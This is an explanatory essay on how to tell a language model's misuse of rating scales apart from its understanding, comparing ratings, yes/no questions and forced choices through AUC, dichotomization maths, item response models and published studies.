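The right side is the chance that a random high item feels stronger than a random low one. It is also the expected accuracy in a forced choice, where the respondent sees one item of each kind and has to pick the high one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that calculating the AUC from ratings simulates such a choice. The researcher pairs the items afterwards and assumes that the respondent would have picked the one with the higher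 rating.

In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "Definitely normal" to "Definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of these, counting each tie as half, which gives an AUC of 0.893.

The result needs no assumption that the strengths follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. It does need the following:

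- The respondent forms the same impression of an item whether it appears alone or in a pair.
- In a pair, the respondent picks the stronger item and has no preference for the first or second position.
- The ratings keep the order of the impressions, on a scale fine enough to avoid most ties.

A scale with only five possible answers can't avoid ties, and the AUC from such a coarse scale tends to be slightly low. When Hanley and McNeil fitted smooth curves to the same reader's ratings, the AUC rose to about 0.91.

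Psychologists have tested the other assumptions on people. In *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments* (2018), Kellen, Singmann and colleagues re-analysed two memory experiments in which 63 people studied a list of words and then judged single words and pairs. Earlier eye-tracking work had suggested that people often choose without looking at the second word, which would make the forced choice less accurate than the AUC predicts. Kellen and colleagues found no sign of this. A model fitted only to the answers about single words predicted the choices within pairs well, and their simulations indicated that they would almost certainly have detected it if people had judged only one of the two words in a fifth of the trials. These results don't show whether language models meet the same assumptions.

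Model B's AUC of 0.83 implies that it should pick the high item in about 83% of pairs, a prediction that is useful partly because it can be tested. If B did clearly better, its ratings probably failed to show differences that it could detect, though seeing two items together might also have improved its judgment. If B did worse, a preference for one position would be an obvious possible cause.

### Cutting the ratings into yes and no

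Researchers sometimes turn ratings into two classes after collecting them, for example by counting every answer above the midpoint as a yes. The resulting binarised rating looks like an answer to a yes/no question, although the model answered on a rating scale.

Models A and B rate all six items above the midpoint of 4. Splitting the scale at the midpoint turns all twelve answers into yes, so each model is right on three of the six items. That 50% accuracy is no better than chance, even though A orders the items perfectly. Model C also gets 50%, whether its two answers of exactly 4 count as yes or as no. After the split, accuracy can't distinguish a model that orders the items perfectly from one whose ratings are unrelated to the human ones.

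Moving the cut helps Models A and B. Model A gets all six items right with a cut at 5.6, and Model B gets five out of six with a cut between 5 and 7. Model C stays at 50% wherever the cut goes, because it gave the same three ratings to the high items as to the low ones. But a researcher needs the human answers to find the best cut, and could use them to calculate the AUC instead, which is simpler and more informative. Even the best cut discards differences between ratings on the same side of it. If only "Probably abnormal" and "Definitely abnormal" count as yes among the five possible answers about the brain scans, the reader recognises 86% of the abnormal scans and 78% of the normal ones. The average is 82%, compared with an AUC of 89%, and the other possible cuts do worse.

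A single cut can also reverse a comparison between two respondents. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Tim and John each see 1,000 objects and later have to pick them out from among 1,000 new ones. Tim recognises 900 of the old objects but also says yes to 500 new ones. John recognises 800 and says yes to 150 new ones. John is right 82.5% of the time and Tim 70%, and John also scores higher on the more sophisticated measures in common use.

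In the example, though, Tim has the better memory but says yes too readily. With a stricter threshold, he would recognise 850 old objects and say yes to only 100 new ones, both better results than John's. Nobody could discover this from the yes/no answers alone. Brady and colleagues therefore recommend a forced choice or, where that is unsuitable, collecting confidence ratings and plotting the whole ROC curve.

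Binarising a language model's ratings into yes and no discards information. Whatever pushed Model A's ratings above the midpoint also pushes its binarised answers to yes, so binarising doesn't correct the scale failure and can't replace asking a new binary question.

### Models that estimate scale use separately

A statistical model of the rating process can go further than a single statistic by estimating how a rater uses the scale and how well the rater tells items apart. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, does this for ordered answers. The probability that a rater gives an item answer $k$ or higher is

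$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the item's quality, $b_k$ is the threshold for giving answer $k$ or higher, and $a$ is the discrimination, which measures how sharply the rater's answers respond to quality. Suppose the threshold for a 5 is 1. An item with a quality of exactly 1 gets a 5 or higher half the time. For an item with a quality of 2, the chance is 88% if the discrimination is 2, but 62% if it is 0.5.

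A lenient rater has low thresholds. A rater who answers only 5 or 6 has one threshold within the items' range of quality and the rest outside it, but can still have high discrimination if the better items reliably get a 6. The thresholds therefore describe scale use, and discrimination is the model parameter closest to sensitivity.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to seven language models' ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and generated images. Each language model rated every item with four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version had its own thresholds and discrimination, but all four shared one estimate of the item's quality.

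They used the fit to calculate reliability, the share of variation in the quality estimates that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty. They counted 0.7 as acceptable. Reliability ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for the relevance, fluency and coherence of summaries, but four of the seven models fell below 0.7 on consistency, a fourth quality.

The number of points on the scale strongly affected reliability for some qualities. When the models rated the naturalness of chatbot replies on three points, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. On five points it was between 0.91 and 0.95 for every model, and GPT-4o rose from 0.57 to 0.95. Seven points did not consistently improve it further. A longer scale allows ratings to reflect more of the differences a model can already detect, so the three-point scale was probably too coarse to show some of them.

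However, this analysis estimates quality only from one model's own ratings, so a model that consistently rated summaries by their length would look very reliable. The image ratings had a reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, even though their correlation with human ratings was close to zero.

Choi and colleagues compared the models' quality estimates with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, every model's typical estimate rose with the human score, though at different rates. They call this a calibration mismatch, meaning that the estimates and human scores track the same quality on different scales. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose. They call this a validity gap and suggest that the estimates reflected something else.

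The second diagnosis seems safer than the first. On the text tasks, the correlation between individual model and human ratings was only 0.2 to 0.5. Shifting or stretching the ratings doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so a difference of that kind can't explain such low figures. Uneven scale use, ties and noise in the human ratings may partly explain them, but disagreement about particular texts probably contributes too. Average ratings can rise with the human score despite a lot of such disagreement.

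Quality estimates can also combine ratings from several models. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) does this with the graded response model, giving each model its own thresholds and a weight that grows with the square of its discrimination. Discrimination here measures how well a model tracks what the panel has in common, so a model that rates at random has almost no influence. On three existing sets of human ratings, the combined scores agreed with people better than a plain average did. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent once quality is accounted for, so if all the models make the same mistake, it will count that mistake as quality.

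The Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol used for hateful comments is stricter, because it gives every rater the same discrimination and lets them differ in severity. On a scale built from human ratings, all nine language models were less severe than the median person, which could simply reflect a tendency to choose higher answers. But when Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models flagged comments more readily than their overall severity predicted when the question was about hate speech in general, and mostly less readily when it was about dehumanisation, violence or genocide. The examples the researchers read suggest that models take the severe questions more literally than people do, a difference in interpretation that a single severity figure would have hidden.

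They also reversed the order of the ten questions without changing the comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, this divided the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by 1.84. The effect was significant only for the four least capable models, so for those models a severity score partly reflects the order of the questions.

Kriegmair and Wulff's April 2026 study also aims to separate response bias from differences over particular items, but it doesn't use item response theory. It uses a linear mixed model, which treats the ratings as ordinary numbers and adds up the influences on them. They had ten open models rate about 107,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete or how funny a word is, with five random draws each time. For word $i$, model $j$ and draw $k$, the rating is

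$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is what the models agree on about the word, $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's own view of that word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is random noise. On average, agreement accounted for 32.1% of the variation and the models' own views for 16.9%, with general tendencies and noise making up the rest. The share for the models' own views ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data without any such views, the same analysis never found more than 0.033%, so chance is not the explanation.

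Part of the 16.9% could, however, come from models that use more or less of the scale. The equation's only term for response bias is $\beta_j$, which shifts all of a model's ratings by the same amount. Model A's ratings are on average 1.6 points higher than the human means, and after subtracting that, A is still 2.4 points too high on the lowest item and 2.4 too low on the highest. The equation would treat these remaining differences as disagreement about the items, when A's ratings are only closer together. Replacing $\tau_i$ with $c_j\tau_i$, where $c_j$ is a multiplier for each model, would separate this compression from real disagreement about words.

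## How does a binary version separate scale use from understanding?

If a model answers 5 to everything, its ratings have no variation to re-analyse, so the researcher has to ask a new question. A binary question requires less skill with scales to answer well, though how much less depends on the design.

### One comment in four designs

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, had models rate short customer comments from 1 to 5. One comment, with a reference rating of 2 for satisfaction, begins "I managed to complete my order but it was frustrating". To rate it, a model needs four thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring numbers, and must apply them consistently across comments.

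The yes/no question "Is this customer satisfied?" leaves only one of the four thresholds and stops models from choosing the midpoint or favouring particular numbers. But models can still disagree about what "satisfied" means. The order did go through, so a model that takes the word to mean "got what they came for" will say yes, while one that takes it to mean "pleased" will say no, even though it may not have understood the comment any better. Leniency can therefore still affect the answers, and some models also favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question.

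A forced choice adds a second comment, such as "It was okay. Nothing terrible but nothing great" (reference rating 3), and asks which customer is more satisfied. This needs no threshold at all. Suppose the model forms an impression of strength $x$ and its scale use turns this into a reported value $g(x)$. The function $g$ may shift, squeeze or bend the impressions, as long as it keeps their order. Then

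$$g(x_A) > g(x_B) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x_A > x_B$$

so the model makes the same choice whatever $g$ is, and leniency, severity and compression all drop out. Most vision research uses forced choices rather than yes/no questions, and UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a university teaching page, explains that they are less open to the observer's bias. A preference for the first or second position can remain, but the researcher can balance it by showing each pair in both orders.

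The forced choice also loses information because it doesn't show the level of either item. The model would choose between two furious customers in the same way as between two delighted ones. Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, warn that a large preference for one option may only mean that it is poor and the other is very poor.

A third design asks a series of yes/no questions at rising thresholds:

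1. Did the customer find anything at all satisfactory?
2. Was the experience at least acceptable overall?
3. Was the customer pleased overall?
4. Was the customer very pleased?

For the frustrated customer, the answers should be yes, no, no, no. Adding one to the number of yes answers gives the rating of 2. The questions use the same four thresholds as the scale, but the researcher has put each one into words and the model never has to pick a number. The researcher can also check the answers for consistency, since a customer can't be very pleased without being pleased. Only five of the sixteen possible patterns are consistent, so a model that answered at random would pass this check 31% of the time.

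A checklist asks about more concrete criteria, such as whether the customer completed the order, whether anything went wrong, whether the customer sounds annoyed, and whether the customer praises anything. These questions leave less room for disagreement about thresholds, though "annoyed" still needs one. But the researcher chooses the criteria and their weights, and so decides how far a completed order makes up for the frustration. Because this weighing is a large part of judging satisfaction, a model can do well on a checklist by finding the evidence without being able to judge overall satisfaction.

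### Reading the two results together

A researcher who has asked for ratings and for binary answers can get four combinations of results:

| Ratings | Binary answers | Conclusion the results permit | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The model is sensitive to the property and uses the scale well enough | It follows a cue that usually accompanies the property, such as the number of angry words |
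| Poor | Good | The scale may have caused some of the poor ratings | The binary version demands only a coarse distinction, or gives the model extra help |
| Good | Poor | The model is sensitive to the property, and the binary format conceals it | A few extreme items produced the good score for the ratings |
| Poor | Poor | Neither version gives evidence of understanding | One fault, such as leniency or a misread instruction, spoils both |

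Researchers who add a binary control usually hope for poor ratings and good binary answers. This doesn't prove that the scale was the cause. Imagine a model that can tell pleased customers from displeased ones but nothing finer. Given equal numbers of comments at levels 1, 2, 4 and 5, it could answer every yes/no question correctly, yet its ratings could match the reference exactly only half the time. The result looks like a scale failure, but the model can't tell a furious customer from a mildly annoyed one. (The correlation could still reach 0.95 if the model answered 2 and 4, so exact matches alone are a poor basis for the comparison.)

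The extra help is mostly a problem with forced choices, since the second comment may draw the model's attention to something it would have missed in the first. A researcher can test this by showing the same two comments together and asking for a rating of each. If the ratings improve as much as the choices did, seeing the other comment helped, and the two-option format may have added nothing. In Rilke and Sliwka's study, the model rated job applications more accurately in groups of five, which shows that seeing items together can improve ratings.

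If a model's ratings are good but its binary answers are poor, its threshold for calling a customer satisfied may be in the wrong place. It can order the comments well and still call nearly all the customers satisfied. Alternatively, the ratings may overstate how well the model understands the comments. A few furious and delighted comments can produce a respectable correlation even if the model can't tell the others apart, whereas the accuracy of yes/no answers counts every comment equally.

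Poor results in both versions are the easiest to overinterpret, because they don't prove that a model lacks understanding. If Model A's leniency, described in the previous section, also applies to its yes/no answers, it will do badly in both versions, even though a forced choice would show that it can tell the items apart. Results may also be poor because people disagree so much in their own answers that no model could match them.

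For this reason, a forced choice is usually the better control if there is room for only one. A yes/no question is worth adding when the level matters, for instance when the model will later decide which comments to remove.

### Why 0.60 and 70% can describe the same judgments

Researchers tend to report a correlation for ratings and a percentage of correct answers for binary questions. If a model's ratings correlate with human ratings at 0.60, we would expect its yes/no answers to agree with people's about 70% of the time even if nothing changed except the number of possible answers, so the higher figure would not be evidence of improvement.

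To see why, let $X$ be the model's judgment of an item and $Y$ the human one. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $r$. First split only the model's judgments at the median, and let $D$ be 1 when $X$ is above 0 and −1 when it is below. $D$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with $Y$ is just the average of $D \times Y$. For any given $X$, the average value of $Y$ is $rX$, and $D \times X$ is the size of $X$ without its sign. Therefore

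$$\mathrm{corr}(D, Y) = r\,E[DX] = r\,E|X| = r\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.798\,r$$

With $r = 0.60$ this gives 0.48. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, drew psychologists' attention to this loss and compared it to discarding about 38% of the cases.

Now split the human judgments as well. We can write $Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is a normal variable unrelated to $X$. If we plot $X$ against $Z$, the points form a round cloud, with every direction from the centre equally likely. The line $X = 0$ cuts the cloud in half, and so does the line $Y = 0$. The angle between the two lines is $\arccos r$. The model and the people disagree about an item when its point falls between the lines, in one of two opposite wedges. Together the wedges take up $2\arccos r$ of the full circle of $2\pi$, so

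$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.60$, the angle is 53.1 degrees. Dividing by 180 gives 29.5% disagreement, or about 70% agreement. The correlation between the two sets of yes/no answers is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. This equals $2\arcsin(r)/\pi$, or 0.41 here. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives this formula and corrects Cohen, who applied the factor 0.798 twice, which would give 0.38.

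| Correlation of the original judgments | After splitting one | After splitting both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 86% |

So neither the drop in correlation from 0.60 to 0.41 nor the 70% agreement reflects a change in understanding. A forced choice between randomly paired items gives the same 70%, because the differences between two random items also correlate at 0.60. A real improvement would have to exceed these figures. For example, 80% agreement between the yes/no answers would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.81, since $r = \sin(\pi\phi/2)$, where $\phi$ is the correlation between the two sets of answers (0.60 at 80% agreement).

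These calculations assume normal distributions and a split at the median. Cohen thought that the factor of 0.798 might be 1% to 15% higher in real data. The factor falls as the cut moves off centre. At one standard deviation from the mean it is 0.66, which reduces the correlation of 0.60 to 0.40. Nobody controls where the cut falls when a model answers a yes/no question, so some loss of this kind is likely.

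Chance can also make a split look beneficial. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30 and split one variable at the median. The split raised the correlation in 2,430 of the samples, although it must lower it in the population. With a population correlation of 0.50, the split raised the correlation in about 10% of samples of 50 and 4% of samples of 100. A binary version that beats the ratings on a few dozen items may therefore do so by chance.

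Accuracy on yes/no questions can't be compared directly with accuracy on forced choices either. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) sets out how the two designs differ within that theory. Suppose that the impressions of high and low items form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A respondent with a threshold exactly halfway between them gets 69% of the yes/no questions right. In a forced choice, the difference between the two impressions has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the same respondent is right 76% of the time. If the threshold is instead one standard deviation below the average low item, the yes/no figure drops to 57%, even though sensitivity is the same in all three cases.

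### How reliable people are in each format

These comparisons use people's answers as the standard, and those answers may be more reliable in one format than in the other. In the study by Wolfert and colleagues, 100 people judged how human-like an animated figure's gestures were. Each person rated individual videos from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of videos, with "equal" as a third option. The reliability of the averaged answers was 0.77 for the choices and 0.62 for the ratings. Both formats led to the same conclusions about which gesture-generating system was better.

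This difference in reliability affects how well a model can score. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* gives the standard formula, which the paper applies to correlations between any two imperfect measures:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. A perfect model, with a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, would have an expected correlation of about 0.79 with the ratings and 0.88 with the choices. Switching from ratings to choices would make the model appear to improve by 0.09, but only because the human choices contain less noise.

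Across videos, the rank correlation between the two formats was only about 0.45. Noise in both sets of answers lowers it, and the scoring probably does too, because people always compared a video with another version of the same spoken sentence. A mediocre video paired with a terrible one would win its comparisons but still get mediocre ratings.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison with experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They used both ratings from 1 to 5 and pairwise choices that allowed ties. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the choices and 0.697 for the ratings. Agreement was higher for the choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of quality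 and kind of painting.

An expert gave each painting one rating per quality but compared it with about 24 others, so the comparisons contained more information. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage persisted when they equalised the number of judgments. With only five possible ratings for fifty paintings, many ties were also unavoidable, and ties make a ranking less precise. Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings to measure how good the paintings were. When they turned the comparisons into scores by two methods, the results differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale if they fixed some paintings at their agreed ratings, and 0.282 if they didn't.

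Choosing between two items can be more or less reliable than rating them, depending on how the items are paired. In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018), people judged 300 English sentences, half acceptable and half unacceptable according to published work in linguistics. Some people chose between two matched sentences that differed in the feature a linguist was studying. Others rated single sentences on five unnumbered buttons from "Bad" to "Good", and also chose between sentences paired at random. On retesting, the matched choices were the most reliable, followed by the ratings, and the random choices were among the least reliable.

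Langsford and colleagues then checked how often each method could detect a difference within the 150 matched pairs. They found no difference in 11 pairs using the matched choices, 24 using the ratings and 49 using the random choices. The weakness of the random choices came largely from the scoring, which counted how often a sentence was chosen over the others it happened to be paired with. When a statistical model was used to place all the sentences on a common scale from the same choices, failures fell from 49 to 31, and reliability rose close to that of the ratings. The matched choices were sometimes inconsistent in small samples, significantly favouring one sentence in the first test and the other in the second.

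Choices among more than two items can require even fewer judgments. In best-worst scaling, people see four items and pick the highest and the lowest, which settles five of the six possible comparisons. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that three such annotations per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term when people judged the sentiment of words and phrases.

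People generally order things more consistently by choosing between two of them than by rating each one, provided that the pairs are well chosen or the scoring accounts for what each item was compared with. A model that also does better with choices may therefore have the same kind of difficulty with scales that people do.

### What a fair comparison needs

The binary version should use the same items as the ratings, because otherwise the difference in scores may come from easier items. In a forced choice, almost any model will look competent if the pairs contrast a furious customer with a delighted one, so the researcher should draw the pairs at random or report how far apart the items in each pair are.

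The binary version should keep middling items, such as a comment with a rating of 3. "Is this customer satisfied?" has no obvious right answer for such a comment, but the researcher can compare the model's probability of answering yes with the share of people who answer yes. Leaving out the middle makes any relationship look stronger. In *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, Fowler gives an example in which employees' test scores correlate at 0.36 with their job performance. Comparing the best 30% with the worst 30% gives an effect size (the spread between the groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups) of 0.44. Comparing the best and worst 10% gives 0.67. Fowler recommends extreme groups for detecting a relationship efficiently, but they don't suit a comparison with ratings of the full range.

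A binary version can separate scale use from understanding only if people answer it too. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used 213 news headlines that eight people had rated for sentiment from 1 to 7. The models either rated the headlines from 1 to 6 or sorted them into positive and negative. For the sorting, the study used the neutral labels K and L and swapped their meanings in half the trials, which is a careful way to handle a preference for one label. But the models' scale lacked the midpoint that the human scale had, and the people never had to call a nearly neutral headline positive or negative. If the models' answers shift between formats, the study can't show whether people's answers would have shifted too.

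When people have answered in both formats, the useful measure is the model's gain from switching to binary questions minus the human gain. One way to measure the human gain is to score each person against the average of the others, first on the ratings and then on the binary answers. If people gain as much as the model does, the model has no more trouble with the scale than they do.

Every score should also be reported with its chance level. This is 50% for a balanced set of yes/no questions, but balance is easily lost. If two respondents each say yes to 16% of items, they will agree on 73% of them even when their answers are unrelated. That is more than the 70% agreement that a correlation of 0.60 produces when ratings are split at the median. Reporting both the agreement expected by chance and the score of a model that always gives the same answer helps keep readers from overrating such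 figures.

### Checking scale use on easy material

A researcher can also test scale use more directly by giving the model items so easy to judge that only the conversion into a number could go wrong. Vera Pichardo's study includes such a test, though he designed the study to find out whether a method based on text similarity could replace language models as raters of survey answers. He needed the models' own accuracy for comparison.

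His test set had 69 comments about shopping and products, covering eight topics such as satisfaction, trust and value, with reference ratings spread fairly evenly from 1 to 5. In most of them the customer more or less states the verdict. For example, one comment with a reference rating of 4 begins "I mostly agree". Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the reference exactly on 60 of the 69 comments (87%) and GPT-4o on 57 (83%), and neither was ever more than one point off. By comparison, always answering 3 would match about 20% exactly and come within one point on about 60%.

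The check gives similar results after small changes. Replacing the general labels at the ends of the scale with topic-specific ones left Claude at 60 correct and lowered GPT-4o from 57 to 55. When Vera Pichardo removed the survey question and left only the customer's answer and the labels, Claude matched 62 and GPT-4o 59, so the models evidently needed little besides the answer and the scale.

It is hard to say how close this is to perfect, because he set all the reference ratings himself. Before running any model, he marked about 14 of the 69 as ones that a second person might reasonably rate differently, usually by a point. He puts the highest meaningful score at roughly 87% to 90%, which Claude reached. Even so, eight of Claude's nine errors were one point too low, so Claude may rate slightly harshly, or he may have rated slightly generously.

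A second part of the study shows why each item's correct rating has to be certain. Claude wrote 345 comments, each aimed at a particular rating, and then rated them without being told the target. Exact matches fell to 73%, and comments aimed at a 2 received ratings that averaged 0.66 points below the target. Claude may have rated too severely, or it may have written comments that deserved a 1. GPT-4o matched the target on 75% of the same comments and also tended to rate below it, so the comments themselves could well be the cause.

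A model that passes such a check probably has no general inability to use a five-point scale. The result is weaker evidence about other scales and other properties. Jo and colleagues found that changing the scale disturbed ratings of toxicity far more than ratings of sentiment, so a check on customer satisfaction, which is close to sentiment, may miss problems with other properties. A model may also use a scale properly in clear cases but default to one number when it is unsure. The check should therefore use exactly the same scale, labels and property as the main task.

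For the fake watch question, the researcher could also supply the judgment, telling the model that nearly everyone regards a certain object as a watch but with some hesitation, and asking which of the five answers fits. A model that chooses "Definitely yes" has a problem with the scale, regardless of how it judges watches. If it chooses "Probably yes" here but "Definitely yes" for the fake watch itself, its use of the labels is a less likely cause of the problem, and its judgment of fake watches is a more likely one.

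## What happened when studies asked in both formats?

Few researchers have added a binary version to a graded task to test whether the rating scale caused a model's failures. Most studies that used both formats were designed to measure something else, such as how much a model's opinions depend on the wording, so they offer only indirect evidence about failures caused by the scale.

### A binary version built as a control

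*The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) tested whether language models can tell that "baby boy" makes sense as a single idea and "goat sky" doesn't. Grammar alone is enough to reject "ball red", because English puts the adjective before the noun, but rejecting "ball beach" takes some knowledge of balls and beaches.

The human ratings came from an earlier experiment in which 150 people rated such phrases from 0 ("makes no sense") to 4 ("makes complete sense"). Many of the nonsense phrases were meaningful phrases with the word order reversed. Riccardi and Desai dropped 392 phrases with an average rating between 1.5 and 2.5 and gave the remaining 1,768 to the April 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, all long since replaced.

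The first results suggested a problem with the scale. The original instructions gave one example each for 0, 2 and 4, and the models hardly used 1 and 3. Riccardi and Desai added examples for those two ratings, but the models still gave most phrases a 2 or a 3. By contrast, people's average ratings had two peaks, one for phrases that made sense and one for nonsense.

A rating counted as a failure if it had less than a 5% chance of coming from the spread of human answers to that phrase. For example, GPT-3.5 rated "the cake apple" higher than 95% of people would, and Bard rated "the dog sled" lower than 95% would. GPT-4 failed on 23.4% of all the phrases, Bard on 42.7% and GPT-3.5 on 49.3%. Bard and GPT-3.5 failed even more often on the 868 phrases that people agreed about most, where even a 2 is a failure if almost everybody answers 0.

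Riccardi and Desai then considered whether the models understood the phrases and merely had difficulty with a numerical scale. To check, they asked for one of two answers: "nonsense" if the phrase makes no sense or very little, and "makes sense" if it makes a lot of sense or complete sense. These are the results for the 868 phrases:

| | Failed ratings | Says "makes sense" to meaningful phrases | Says "makes sense" to nonsense phrases | $d'$ | Reported AUC | Predicted forced choice |
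|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 57.9% | 78% | 51% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.4% | 95% | 65% | 1.23 | 0.65 | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 23.2% | 87% | 7% | 2.58 | 0.90 | 97% |

$d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the bell curves for meaningful phrases and for nonsense. The two columns of "makes sense" answers follow from the published values of $d'$ and response bias. The last column is the accuracy that signal detection theory predicts if the model had to pick the meaningful phrase out of a pair.

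The reported AUC needs some care. A set of yes/no answers gives only one point on the ROC curve, with hit rate $H$ and false alarm rate $F$. Joining that point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}$$

which is simply the average of the model's accuracy on meaningful phrases and its accuracy on nonsense. For GPT-3.5 this is (0.95 + 0.35)/2 = 0.65. Unlike an AUC calculated from ratings, it goes down when a model says yes too readily, even if the model tells the phrases apart fairly well.

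Bard and GPT-3.5 therefore have nearly the same AUC for different reasons. GPT-3.5 separates the phrases better but is much more lenient, which doesn't affect a forced choice. The prediction of 81% assumes that both bell curves have the same width, which a single point can't test, as with Tim and John in the object recognition example. Still, GPT-3.5 had the worst ratings of the three models but a higher $d'$ than Bard, as we would expect if the same leniency had damaged both its ratings and its binary answers.

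The control supports a narrower conclusion than Riccardi and Desai's, that the weakness lies in the models' knowledge of meaning. Numbers were clearly not the whole problem, since two of the three models did badly on yes/no questions. Bard's result probably reflects weak judgment. A misplaced threshold could explain a good part of GPT-3.5's result, and switching to yes/no questions doesn't remove that threshold.

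GPT-4's 23% failure rate on the ratings can't be compared directly with its AUC of 0.90 on the binary questions, because the two figures measure different things. The results look like a problem with the scale, but a fair comparison would need an AUC calculated from GPT-4's own ratings from 0 to 4, which Riccardi and Desai don't report. They also had no binary answers from people, and instead took the correct answers from the human ratings after removing the phrases in the middle. The binary questions had no suitable answer for phrases that made *some* sense, which is how the models had rated a great many phrases on the scale.

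Riccardi and Desai published a later version of the test with Xuan Yang in *Scientific Reports*. In a University of South Carolina article (2024), Desai said chatbots can fail at simple tasks "that even children can do".

Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. They reported that the models were biased towards yes and failed to tell good sentences from bad ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, 2024) re-evaluated the models with methods more common in the field and concluded that the models capture human judgments well. They point out that people can produce well-formed sentences without being able to state the rules behind them. So poor yes/no answers are weak evidence of missing knowledge, especially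 when most of the answers are yes.

### When the binary answers are the worse ones

If scales were the main obstacle, removing them should bring models closer to people, but Lu, Zhang and Wang found nearly the opposite in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answer as survey respondents of specified age, sex, education and politics. Each model answered as the same respondents in both formats, so differences between respondents can't explain differences between formats.

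The first task used 210 value statements, ranging from "Abortion should be a legal option" to "Thanksgiving should be moved to a different date". Most models answered each statement as about 30 different respondents, once on a scale from 0 ("completely oppose") to 10 ("completely support") and once with yes or no. Lu and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as yes and below 5 as no, and assigned exact fives at random.

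| Format | Share supporting the statement |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10, binarised | 74.5% |
| Yes for support, no for opposition | 60.7% |
| 1 for support, 0 for opposition | 65.7% |
| 0 for support, 1 for opposition | 58.7% |

Ratings and binary answers rose and fell together across the statements, so the models were judging something similar in both formats. But a statement typically needed a rating some way above 5, the midpoint of the scale, before the model would support it in a binary answer. Swapping the digits changed the size of this gap but didn't close it, and the models showed no statistically significant preference for either digit.

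Either format could explain this gap. The models may give sixes and sevens too often, or they may refuse too often when they can only answer yes or no. The value statements have no correct answers, so they can't show which format is responsible.

The second task used the 213 news headlines described earlier, for which there were human ratings of sentiment. With the binarised ratings from 1 to 6, models called 39.9% of headlines positive. With the neutral labels K and L this fell to 24.6%, and with yes for positive it was 23.2%. (When the question was whether the headline was *negative*, the share judged positive jumped to 59.3%, because the models favoured "no". Biases of this kind belong to the next section.)

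The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 or more. Lu and colleagues found no significant overall bias in the models' ratings, but they found a significant bias towards negative verdicts in the binary answers. On this evidence, the rating scale worked better than the binary question, which was supposed to be simpler.

The headline results are uncertain. The estimated bias of the ratings was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to 0.64, so the bias could well be large in either direction. The interval for the binary answers, −1.74 to −0.02, barely excluded zero. The 15-point drop in positive verdicts had a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 4 for the 14-point drop between ratings and yes/no answers in the first task. The five models evidently differed a good deal on headlines, and the shift on value statements is the firmer finding.

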